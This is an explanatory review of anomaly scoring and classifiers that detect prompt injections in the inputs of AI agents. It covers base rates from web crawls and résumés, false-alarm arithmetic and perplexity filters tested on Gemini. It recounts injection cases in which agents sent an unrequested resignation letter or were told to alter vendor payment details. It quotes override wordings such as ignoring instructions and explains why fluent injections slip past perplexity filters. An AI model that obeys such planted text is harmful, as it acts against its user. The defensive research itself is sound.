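# Anomaly scoring of untrusted inputs to AI agents: detecting injected instructions and the cost of false alarms

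## Injected instructions and detectors: the background

Anomaly scoring of untrusted inputs is a defense for AI agents, programs that use a large language model to carry out a user's request by calling tools such as an email client, a web browser or a bank's payment interface. Agents read text that strangers wrote, and some of it contains instructions meant to redirect them. The defense scores each piece of this text by how suspicious it looks, and holds back or re-checks whatever scores too high. Some harmless text also scores too high, and these false alarms can cause a failed task, a missing piece of data or an unnecessary second check.

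### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The user makes a request, such as to pay the bill in a certain file. The language model responds with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, here the file reader and the name of the file. Ordinary software runs the tool and appends the result to the model's input. The model then processes the longer input and produces either another tool call or a final answer.

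Everything in this loop reaches the model as one stream of tokens (words and fragments of words). Tags in the stream label one stretch as the user's and another as a tool's, and developers train models to give tool text less authority. But the model has only learned to follow the tags, and nothing forces it to. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer the source of a text more from how it sounds than from its tag, so a model can give a command in a web page a user's authority because it reads like a user's command.

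Databases had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL, the standard database language, a programmer can fix in advance which part of a query is instruction and which is data, and the database engine will then never execute the data. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens before it and has no such separation. David C draws this contrast in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and therefore thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

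*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine leading models of the time and found no dedicated mechanism in any of them for telling instructions from data. Neither rewording the prompts nor further training produced a model that separated them reliably and stayed useful. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes building such a mechanism into the model. An ordinary model converts a word into the same list of numbers whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data. ASIDE rotates the numbers for data, so instructions and data are represented differently from the start. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training.

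### An email and an uploaded file

The missing boundary makes indirect prompt injection ("injection" for short) possible. In an injection, an attacker plants text in content an agent reads, instructing the agent to do something its user did not ask for. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker they describe needs no access to the agent or to the user's account, and only has to write something the agent will later retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a file in a public code repository.

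OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an email injection against the company's own browser agent. An automated attacker, a language model trained to find such weaknesses, placed an email in a test user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

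Criminals also hide instructions for AI systems in phishing emails. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports findings that the security company Barracuda published in October 2026. In one case, hidden text in an invoice email instructed the AI summarizing it to add a fake priority action that changed a vendor's payment details. The senders hid such text in HTML comments, invisible type or zero-width characters, so the human recipient saw nothing odd.

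*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes a file injection by the organizers of the machine-learning conference ICML, who put hidden instructions in the PDF of every submitted paper. The instructions told any language model to include two phrases in its review, drawn for each paper from a list of 170,000. The organizers used the phrases to identify 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models but gave the PDF to a chatbot anyway and pasted in its output. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. The purpose was to enforce a rule, but the method worked the same way as an attack, since the reviewers who uploaded the files had not asked for those phrases. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the screening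 system to approve the candidate for interview.

### A detector in the loop

A detector is a program that scores untrusted input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) studies a detector that screens every tool result before the model sees it. If it flags a result, the system either drops that result or stops the task and asks a human. Other arrangements are less drastic. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes layered systems in which a fast first filter only decides which inputs go to a slower second check. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), a language model removes the suspicious passages from each tool result and passes on the rest.

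The alternatives to detection are training the model to ignore planted instructions and restricting what the agent may do regardless of what it has read. Liu considers detectors the easiest of the three defenses to adopt, because they require no change to the agent or the model.

In one of Liu's examples of a false alarm, a user asks a banking agent to update a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns the confirmation "Password updated." PIGuard, a freely available detector, gives this message the highest possible score, 1.00. A system that drops flagged results would fail the task even though there was no attack. Liu calls a task "blocked" if the detector flags at least one of its harmless tool results.

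### From a score to a decision

The detector's score becomes a decision through the threshold. Take an invented test with 100 injected and 1,000 harmless tool results, and count what a detector does at two settings:

| Threshold | Injected, flagged | Injected, passed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 50 | 950 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 990 |

The detection rate is the share of injected inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate from 5% to 1%, but it also lowers the detection rate from 90% to 60%. The share of flagged inputs that actually contain injections depends on both rates and on how common injections are. They are very rare on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports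 about 12,000 confirmed injections in 1.2 billion web addresses.

False alarms add up when an agent needs several tool results for one task. If a task needs ten harmless results and the detector has a 5% false-positive rate, with independent errors, it blocks the task with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At a 1% rate, the probability is about 10%. Real errors are not independent, because a detector that flags a particular confirmation message will flag it every time. It therefore blocks some tasks on every attempt and never blocks others.

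For this reason, many researchers first fix the false-positive rate, often at 1%, and then report the resulting detection rate. They set the threshold using only harmless inputs, so that the 1% with the highest scores lie above it. Liu sets it on the same harmless results used in the test and acknowledges that this favors the detectors, since in deployment the threshold must be set beforehand.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random injected input scores higher than a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The invented test contains 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 such pairs, and if the injected result has the higher score in 96,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.96. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every injection when the threshold is set for few false alarms. Suppose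 that 20 of the 1,000 harmless results score above every injected one, and the other 980 score below every injected one. The AUROC is then 0.98, but a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless results (ten of them) catches no injections.

### Anomaly detection and classification

In the strict sense, an anomaly detector learns only from normal data and flags departures from it. A simple one could record the lengths of a few thousand results from one tool, compute their mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and score a new result of length *x* as |*x* − *m*| / *s*. If confirmations from the password tool average 40 characters with a standard deviation of 10, a result of 400 characters scores 36. Practical detectors measure far more than length, but they too are trained without any examples of attacks.

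A classifier, by contrast, learns from labeled examples of both harmless and injected inputs, and usually outputs a probability that an input is injected. All fifteen detectors in Liu's study are classifiers. People in the field often loosely call a classifier's output an "anomaly score" as well.

The two approaches raise false alarms on different kinds of harmless text. An anomaly detector can in principle catch a new attack, but it will also flag harmless text that is rare, such as the first invoice in Finnish or a customer's unusually long complaint. A classifier is trained on examples of attacks, but as Kale and Vishwanath point out, it learns whatever happens to separate its training examples, which may be the formatting of the attacks or the point in the conversation at which they arrive. PIGuard's false alarm on the password confirmation is a classifier's error. The confirmation was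 a very ordinary result for that tool, so a scorer trained on the tool's own past results would arguably have let it through.

### Five things an input can be anomalous against

An input is unusual only relative to some standard. Detectors for agents use at least five such standards, which differ in what the scorer needs access to and which attacks it can detect.

The least demanding kind of anomaly scorer compares a text with ordinary language. It needs only the text itself, which it scores by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. Random-looking strings that an attacker has found by automated search have very high perplexity, but a polite, grammatical request to forward a file does not, because its language is ordinary.

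Untrusted input can also be compared with a narrower standard, the usual output of the tool that returned it. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) notes that an agent typically needs only part of what a tool returns, and that this part often has a strict format. A paragraph of instructions doesn't fit a field that should hold a date or an email address. The defense therefore has a language model extract only the necessary values, subject to constraints on format and logic. This works less well when the agent needs free text, such as the body of an email, which has no format that an injection would break.

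A scorer can also compare the input with the user's request. Kale and Vishwanath count text in a tool result as an injection only if it tells the agent to depart from that request. A reminder to bring a laptop to a meeting is a harmless instruction addressed to a person, but a detector that sees only the text may struggle to distinguish it from an injection. Liu tests language models that receive the request along with the tool result, and the filter that Bhagwatkar and colleagues built also receives the request. However, some attacks stay close to the request. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation while one hotel's listing instructs the model always to pick that hotel. An agent that follows the instruction still returns a recommendation, but a corrupted one.

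Other scorers use a language model's hidden states, the large arrays of numbers it produces as it processes text. A scorer can compare these with the states that harmless inputs usually produce. TaskTracker, which Kale and Vishwanath describe, uses the difference between the states before and after the model reads outside data. The main restriction is that most companies that sell a model's output do not expose its internals. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) therefore assumes an operator who runs an open-weight model and has a set of benign examples that the attacker cannot alter. A score can be used to stop a tool call if it is available before the model writes anything, but a score that depends on the model's response is useful only for monitoring or late intervention.

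The last of the five is the agent's usual behavior. The scorer examines the agent's tool calls rather than the text that prompted them. An agent asked to draft an out-of-office reply has no reason to send the chief executive a resignation letter, even if the email that prompted it looked innocent. David C recommends that operators work out what normal functioning looks like and log tool use and failed calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early attempts may leave traces. The agent has already read the injection when it makes a tool call, so the check prevents harm only if it runs before the tool does.

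### AgentDojo

Most of the experiments on these scorers use AgentDojo, a test bed that Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in June 2024. It simulates four settings, each with its own tools and invented data. Every user task in a setting meets every attacker task, and the first version had 629 combinations:

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker tasks | Combinations | Example of an attacker task |
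|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |

The version that Bhagwatkar and colleagues used has 949. The simulated data contains placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and the test software fills them with an injection. The injected text therefore sits inside realistic content rather than only at the end of a tool result. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) singles out this feature. The agent then runs the task, which may take up to eighteen tool calls. Afterwards, fixed program code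 checks the simulated accounts to see whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model for this check because a successful injection might hijack that model too.

An injection's success depends heavily on its wording. Against GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, a bare "TODO" followed by the attacker's task succeeded in 4% of cases. A formatted message that addressed the model by name, carried the user's signature and asked it to do the attacker's task first succeeded in 58%. Newer models resist better, but not fully. With the same template, the six open models that Kale and Vishwanath ran carried out the attacker's task in 9% to 30% of runs.

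AgentDojo also comes with a detector, a small classifier from the company ProtectAI that reads every tool result and aborts the task if it flags one. It cut the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o from 58% to 8%. The share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 50% to 21%, but that drop includes both false alarms and tasks aborted because the detector correctly flagged an attack. Runs without any attack show the effect of false alarms alone. For these runs, Bhagwatkar and colleagues list 41% of user tasks as solved with this detector. The undefended agent solved 69% in the original tests and 83% in theirs.

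Results from AgentDojo call for some caution. Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider its standard attacks weak. Their simple filter cut the attacks' success rate to zero, which they took as evidence that the benchmark is too easy, not that the problem is solved. Liu adds that AgentDojo's tool results are synthetic records, tidier than real web pages and documents, and that a result's format alone can change how often a detector flags it.

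## How rare injections are: web pages and résumés

Researchers choose how many inputs in a test bed contain an injection. In one set that Liu built from AgentDojo, 432 of 1,017 tool results (42%) are injected. In deployment, attackers determine this share, called the base rate. A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, depends heavily on the base rate. Two research groups have measured it on a large scale, one for web pages and the other for résumés.

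### 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari and colleagues took their 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed about half of its October 2025 crawl, which covered 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). A machine-learning detector would have been too expensive at this scale, so they searched for phrases instead. They gathered known attack wordings from research papers, blog posts and industry reports, and swapped in synonyms, such as "commands" for "instructions", until they had 3,963 phrases.

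The search found 27,860 matches in the crawl. Two reviewers checked them, labeling near-identical matches as a group and reading the unclear ones individually. They counted a match as an injection if it served as an instruction to an AI system rather than as a quotation or explanation. Only 12,075 matches (43%) qualified, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. The others came from harmless text such as tutorials, documentation, code examples and news articles about prompt injection.

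This gives a base rate of about 8 pages per million. The injected pages are concentrated, averaging 34 per affected host. Site operators placed 81% of the injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in content that third parties publish on a platform, such as job postings. Comments and other user posts, where a stranger can plant text on somebody else's site, contained only 220 injections.

The wording is also repetitive. The researchers added 3,312 confirmed cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. Of these, 95% fit one of 54 templates, meaning fixed wordings with a few variable words. The most common template tells the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. More than half of the injections are meant to disrupt the AI system in similar ways, and about 4,100 are meant to stop it from reusing personal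 information or copyrighted text. Only 13 are meant to extract secrets or the system's own instructions. Most of the site owners seem to want to keep scrapers away.

Google also searched Common Crawl, in *AI threats in the wild* (Brunner, Liu and Pande, April 2026). The researchers matched phrases, used Gemini to check whether the suspicious text belonged on the page, and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were again harmless, and many came from research papers and security articles. The real injections included pranks, search-engine manipulation, attempts to deter AI agents and a few attempts to steal data. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The study supports what Khodayari and colleagues found about the kinds of injection, but it cannot confirm their figure of 8 in a million because Google gives no count or rate.

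### What the crawl leaves out

The web figure is a lower bound because a phrase search finds only wordings close to those on its list. It misses injections in other languages, injections in images, and polite requests that contain no stock phrase. Khodayari and colleagues do not estimate how many they missed.

The pages in a crawl also differ from the pages an agent reads. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling, which excludes most social media, but an agent may spend much of its time in its user's accounts. A hostile site could also recognize AI agents and show the injection only to them. For both reasons, an agent may encounter injections more often than they appear in the crawl.

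Other differences suggest a lower rate for agents. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million, and agents presumably visit popular sites more often. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 injections were in HTTP headers, fields that a server sends before the page, and these reach the model only if the agent's browsing tool passes them on. The figure of 8 per million is therefore the rate for a random address in a public archive, and the rate for a particular agent could be well above or below it.

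### Hidden text in 200,000 résumés

The main evidence on files comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company. Of these, 83,277 came from a system that matches candidates to jobs and date from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several employers' applicant-tracking systems and go back to July 2019.

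An applicant who wants to influence the software without alarming a human recruiter has to hide the text, so the researchers built two detectors that look for hidden text instead of suspicious wording. The first uses rules to pick out type smaller than 4 points, text in nearly the same color as its background, and text that leaves almost no visible ink. About 2% of résumés have such text. A language model, GPT-5, then reads only those excerpts and judges whether someone meant to manipulate the screening. The second detector gives GPT-5 images of the pages and the text that software extracts from the file, and has it identify what is in the text but not in the images. This costs about 1.3 cents per résumé, 134 times as much as the first detector.

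Both detectors processed 62,029 of the résumés, and the researchers checked a sample of the results by hand:

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules and language model only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Weighting these results by group size gives a precision of 86.1% for the first detector and 92.7% for the second. The first detector's false alarms were mostly design features, such as decorative text in the background color or fragments of a watermark. The second detector sometimes flagged visible text as hidden.

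The check for misses is weaker. It found no hidden text in 100 unflagged résumés, but at 95% confidence, the miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Among 61,151 résumés, a 3% rate would mean about 1,800 misses, more than twice as many résumés as the two detectors correctly found.

The researchers used the cheaper detector on the full collection. It flagged 2,030 résumés across the two datasets, 1.19% of the first and 0.91% of the second. They call these rates a lower bound because the detector may miss cases, but the count also includes false alarms. If 86.1% of the flagged résumés are real cases, as in the sample, the detector found about 1,750 real cases, or 0.9% of the full collection. In the longer dataset, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in late 2025.

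*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes candidates who hide instructions in résumés and cites a measured rate of roughly 1%. However, most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found contains no instructions. Such text made up 90.5% of cases in the first dataset and 95.7% in the second, and includes lists of skills, invented experience and requirements copied from the job advertisement. Applicants were already hiding such keywords to get past simpler software in 2019, before screening with language models was common. Only about 140 résumés, or 0.07% of the collection, contained instructions, such as a command to disregard everything else and recommend the candidate. That rate is almost 90 times the rate for web pages.

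The researchers also tested three general-purpose detectors on 100 résumés with confirmed hidden text and 9,900 harmless ones. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to check text for injections, caught 7 of the 100, and 58% of its alarms were correct. PromptGuard, a trained classifier, caught 5, and 46% of its alarms were correct. DataSentinel, a language model trained to be especially sensitive to injected instructions, caught 87, but it flagged more than 9,000 of the 10,000 résumés, and only 0.9% of its alarms were correct. A hidden list of programming languages reads like a visible one, so PromptArmor and PromptGuard could hardly have caught most of these cases from the text alone. Their low detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how well they would catch hidden instructions.

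### From base rate to precision

Suppose a detector screens *N* inputs. Let π be the base rate, *T* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate. There are π*N* injected inputs, of which the detector flags π*TN*. There are (1 − π)*N* harmless inputs, of which it flags (1 − π)*FN*. Precision is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and *N* cancels out:

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*)

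The number of false alarms for each true one is (1 − π)*F* / π*T*. The following table applies both formulas to a detector that catches 80% of injections and flags 1% of harmless inputs:

| Inputs | Base rate | True alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages in the crawl | 8 per million | 6.4 | 10,000 | 0.06% |
| Résumés, hidden instructions only | 0.07% | 560 | 9,993 | 5% |
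| Résumés, any hidden manipulation | 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| Liu's AgentDojo set | 42% | 336,000 | 5,800 | 98% |

This detector raises more than 1,500 false alarms for every true one on web pages, but on Liu's test set 98% of its alarms would be true. The difference comes entirely from the base rate of injections, which neither the detection rate nor the AUROC reflects.

For half of the alarms on web pages to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 6 in a million. Current test sets are far too small to show that a detector achieves this. Liu's largest set of harmless texts has 7,504 items. If a detector flagged none of them, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate is below about 400 in a million.

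A crude method can have a very low false-positive rate. Khodayari and colleagues' phrase search matched 20,350 pages, of which 10,674 contained no injection, a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million. Even at this tiny base rate, 48% of the matched pages therefore contained injections. But the search finds only phrases on its list, so an attacker can evade it by rewording. The first résumé detector wrongly flagged roughly 110 of some 61,300 harmless résumés. This low false-positive rate, 0.18%, is why it reached 86% precision at a base rate of about 1%.

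The false-positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless text. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a classifier that wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary prompts. Even if it caught every injection, its precision at a 1% base rate would be about 45%. The classifier also flagged 31% of harmless prompts they collected from public datasets that touch on security, instructions or the behavior of AI models. At that rate, its precision would be about 3%. Web pages that discuss prompt injection are likely to cause false alarms too, and the phrase search found more of these than pages with real injections.

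A detector with a high false-positive rate can raise far more false alerts than true ones even when attacks are more common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives a figure of 12.2 false alerts per true alert for a detector that examines records of agents' tool calls, when 2% of the records contain an attack.

### Axelsson's argument and its premises

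Intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in, faced this problem long before there were AI agents. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a small hypothetical installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is then 20 per million, about the same order of magnitude as the measured rate for web pages. A detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, its precision falls to about 2%.

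Axelsson concluded that detectors are limited by their ability to suppress false alarms, not their ability to recognize attacks. In the tests he reviewed, the anomaly detectors had false-positive rates several orders of magnitude above what his installation could tolerate. The systems that looked for known attack patterns came closer to a tolerable rate, though he doubted their results would carry over to real networks.

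The formula is not in dispute, but the conclusion also depends on assumptions about people, base rates and the consequences of errors. Axelsson assumed that a security officer reads the alarms and will start to ignore them if half are false. He based this on studies of operators in power stations and factories, because nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security. The assumption fits an agent that stops to ask its user for approval, but not a program that automatically drops every flagged web page, since nobody has to read those alarms. Each false alarm then loses a legitimate page, and these losses add up over a task.

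The next assumption is the base rate. Axelsson called his own figure subjective, and an average over the whole web can be far from the rate one person faces. If an attacker sends one injected email to someone whose agent reads 200 emails that week, the base rate in that inbox is 0.5%, and the detector from the table would have a precision of 29%. Further injected emails would raise the rate. But a company that runs the same detector for millions of users does not know in advance who the targets are, and most of its false alarms will affect people whom nobody is attacking.

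The argument also ignores the cost of mistakes. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that a required false-alarm level does not fully measure a detector, and proposed choosing the response with the lowest expected cost. Let *C* be the cost of a missed attack divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if *C* is greater than the number of false alarms per true one. In their main example, *C* is 500. The best policy for the detector they considered was to ignore its alarms if fewer than about 7 in 100 million sessions were intrusions, treat every session as an intrusion if more than 0.7% were, and follow the detector in between.

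By the same reasoning, if a miss does 500 times as much harm as a false alarm, the alarms that the detector in the table raises on web pages are not worth acting on, because more than 1,500 are false for each true one. For résumés with hidden instructions, only about 18 are false for each true one, so acting on the alarms is clearly worthwhile even though 95% of them are wrong. The detector also misses a fifth of the injections, so at a base rate of 1%, about one in every 490 inputs that it passes is injected. At that rate, if a miss is 500 times as harmful, treating every input as an attack would do slightly less harm than using the detector.

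A missed injection does harm only if the model follows it. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the injections they had found to 13 models asked to summarize the page. The closed-source models followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs, and the small open models in 50 of 1,200. At the closed-source rate, acting on the web alarms would make sense only if a successful attack did about 250,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. This estimate applies only to the injections now on the open web, most of which are crude and not aimed at anything valuable. Someone who writes an injection for a particular agent with access to a bank account will probably succeed more often and do more damage.

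Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks practically worthless, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses and one successful attack is enough to expose a user's private data. His objection applies to the detection rate in the formula, which treats attacks as random draws from a fixed set. A determined attacker can keep trying new wordings until one gets through.

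An operator can also change the base rate by choosing what to check. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers defenses against deceptive calls and other interactions, recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions. Attacks probably make up a larger share of these, and a false alarm is easier to justify when a large transfer is at stake than during a routine call. An agent's operator could check the inputs behind a payment to a new recipient and skip checks on most ordinary web browsing.

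## Perplexity filters and a prompted classifier: Google's tests on Gemini

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model predicts unusually poorly, so unlike a phrase search, it needs no list of attack wordings. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter at Google DeepMind on emails retrieved for Gemini models. They also tested a classifier that asks a language model whether the text contains an injection.

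### The perplexity of a short text

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens))

where the sum runs over all the tokens and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose a model gives the words of "Please pay the invoice" the probabilities 1/10, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/5. Their logarithms are −2.30, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.61, with an average of −1.50, and exp(1.50) is about 4.5. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 4.5 equally likely words at each step. If the last word is instead "iodide", with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises to about 95.

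In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) applied this formula to jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. They used GPT-2, a small early model, to score prompts that ended in a string found by automated search. Nearly 90% of these had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the relevant ones were above 200. But 79 jailbreaks written by people scored about the same as ordinary text.

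### Whole documents and windows

Averaging perplexity over a whole document can hide a short attack. For example, a 1,000-token email might contain 980 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token attack string with a perplexity of 5,000. Averaging the logarithms gives the whole email a perplexity of 22.3, and ordinary emails differ from one another by more than the 2.3 that the attack adds.

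A windowed filter divides the text into short stretches, computes the perplexity of each and uses the highest. With windows of 20 tokens, a window that contains exactly the attack string scores 5,000. If the string is split evenly between two windows, each scores about 316, still well above the surrounding text's score of 20. A fluent injection stands out no more in a window than in the whole document, because each of its words is easy to predict.

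Scoring each window separately also gives harmless text more chances to cross the threshold. The email above has 50 windows. If one harmless window in 1,000 scores too high, and windows are independent, the filter will flag 4.9% of harmless emails of this length.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested plain and windowed perplexity filters on jailbreaks, using five small models to compute perplexity. Both filters caught nearly all the machine-generated attack strings. On ordinary instructions, the plain filter had an average false-positive rate of 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on the model. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one harmless request in ten, and suggested passing high-perplexity text to other defenses instead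 of discarding it.

### The filter on retrieved emails

In the Gemini experiment, a user asks Gemini to summarize an email that contains planted instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. Shi and colleagues generated the instructions with three automated methods. Actor Critic and TAP use a language model to write and revise the text, which produces fluent English. Beam Search produces a plain request followed by a string of unrelated words, such as "cursor barr immense iodide".

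The filter scored only the retrieved email, which is the part an attacker controls. The researchers set its threshold for a false-positive rate of 1% on harmless emails. Its detection rates for attacks on two versions of Gemini 1.5 were:

| Attack method | Wording | Attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash | Attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Ends in gibberish | 75% | 68.75% |
| Actor Critic | Fluent | 0% | 0% |
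| TAP | Fluent | 0% | 0% |

The filter missed every fluent injection but did much better on gibberish. Windows of 20 tokens worked best, catching 81% of the gibberish attacks with no false alarms and about 90% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. These percentages may rest on very few attack texts, since another reported rate, 68.75%, is 11 out of 16.

Even for gibberish, a detection rate of 75% can be misleading, because an attacker needs only one string that gets through. In a later test on Gemini 2.0, with the injection in a calendar event, Shi and colleagues reported the success rate of the best text that each attack method had found. The filter, again set to a 1% false-positive rate, reduced Beam Search's success rate only from 98.6% to 97.8%. At least one string must have scored below the threshold, although the researchers had not tuned the attacks to the filter. TAP's success rate fell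 from 100% to 99.8%, and Actor Critic's fell from 96.8% to 65.4%.

Other tests also found that perplexity filters miss most fluent injections. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) covers injections that replace the user's task with another, using seven simple text tasks such as summarizing and correcting grammar. Depending on the task, the plain filter missed 77% to 100% of the injections, and the windowed filter missed 40% to 99%.

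The closest test from 2026 scores users' queries, not tool results. *PVDetector* (2026) concerns agents restricted to one purpose, such as recipes or travel planning, and includes a perplexity filter for comparison. In one test, the filter flagged only 0.34% of harmless queries, but it missed 1% to 33% of attacks that contained machine-optimized strings and 26% to 98% of other attacks. Even with the same kind of optimized string, it missed 2% of attacks built on one set of queries and 33% of those built on another.

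### Harmless text that is hard to predict

Shi and colleagues warn that code, URLs and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a threshold or window length that suits one kind of text may cause many false alarms on another. For example, if a model processes a random order number in groups of three digits, it can at best give each group a probability of about 1/1,000, so the number alone has a perplexity of about 1,000. A window that is half such numbers and half ordinary text with a perplexity of 20 would score 141. Many tools that agents use routinely return account numbers, tracking links and file identifiers, which are just as unpredictable.

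Alon and Kamfonas found the same problem in a set of more than 170,000 harmless prompts. Code, mathematical expressions, languages other than English, misspellings and odd symbols raised the perplexity, and some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as attacks. High scores were especially common for single words and short phrases, which give the model little earlier text to predict from. Many tool results are equally short, including the "Password updated." message that PIGuard wrongly flagged.

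To solve this, they trained a small classifier on the perplexity and length of each prompt. Attack strings make a prompt long, while many of the harmless prompts with extreme perplexity were very short. The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people. Length would presumably help less with tool results, since a harmless list of transactions or page of code can be long and hard to predict.

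Perplexity also varies widely across ordinary prose. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, used Llama-2-7B to measure the perplexity of clean passages retrieved for questions from three collections. The 495 passages for general factual questions had a mean of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1. The 488 passages for financial questions had a mean of 20.1 and a standard deviation of 13.9. Passages for questions that require combining several facts had a mean of 13.3.

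A threshold set two standard deviations above the mean would be 231 for the general passages and 48 for the financial ones. Applying 48 to both would flag general passages that are normal for their source, and applying 231 to both would miss strings that stand out sharply from the financial text around them. At least one clean general passage must have scored about 390 or more, because perplexity cannot be lower than 1 and the general passages have a mean of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1.

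A threshold can also be unreliable within a single kind of text. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* set a threshold for each task using 100 clean samples, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 1%. On other clean samples from the same tasks, the rate reached 3% for the plain filter and 4% for the windowed one. With 100 samples, a 1% threshold depends on the one or two highest scores.

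An operator could instead set a separate threshold for each tool from a large number of its past results, which is close to what scorers fitted to normal data do. This would reduce the false alarms on order numbers and code, but it would not help with fluent injections. Checking for gibberish need not add much computation, because a model already computes token probabilities as it processes a text.

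### Asking a language model for "yes" or "no"

The prompted classifier works on meaning, so fluent wording does not hide an injection from it as it can from a perplexity filter. Shi and colleagues asked a language model, separate from the one doing the user's task, whether the text contained a prompt injection. They compared the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no". If "yes" had a probability of 0.40 and "no" 0.35, the classifier flagged the text.

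Most of these experiments used ShieldGemma, a language model Google built to detect harmful content. Its input was the full prompt, meaning the system's instructions, the conversation so far and the retrieved email. The template also had a place for Gemini's reply, and included a question about whether that reply broke a rule against following instructions from retrieved data.

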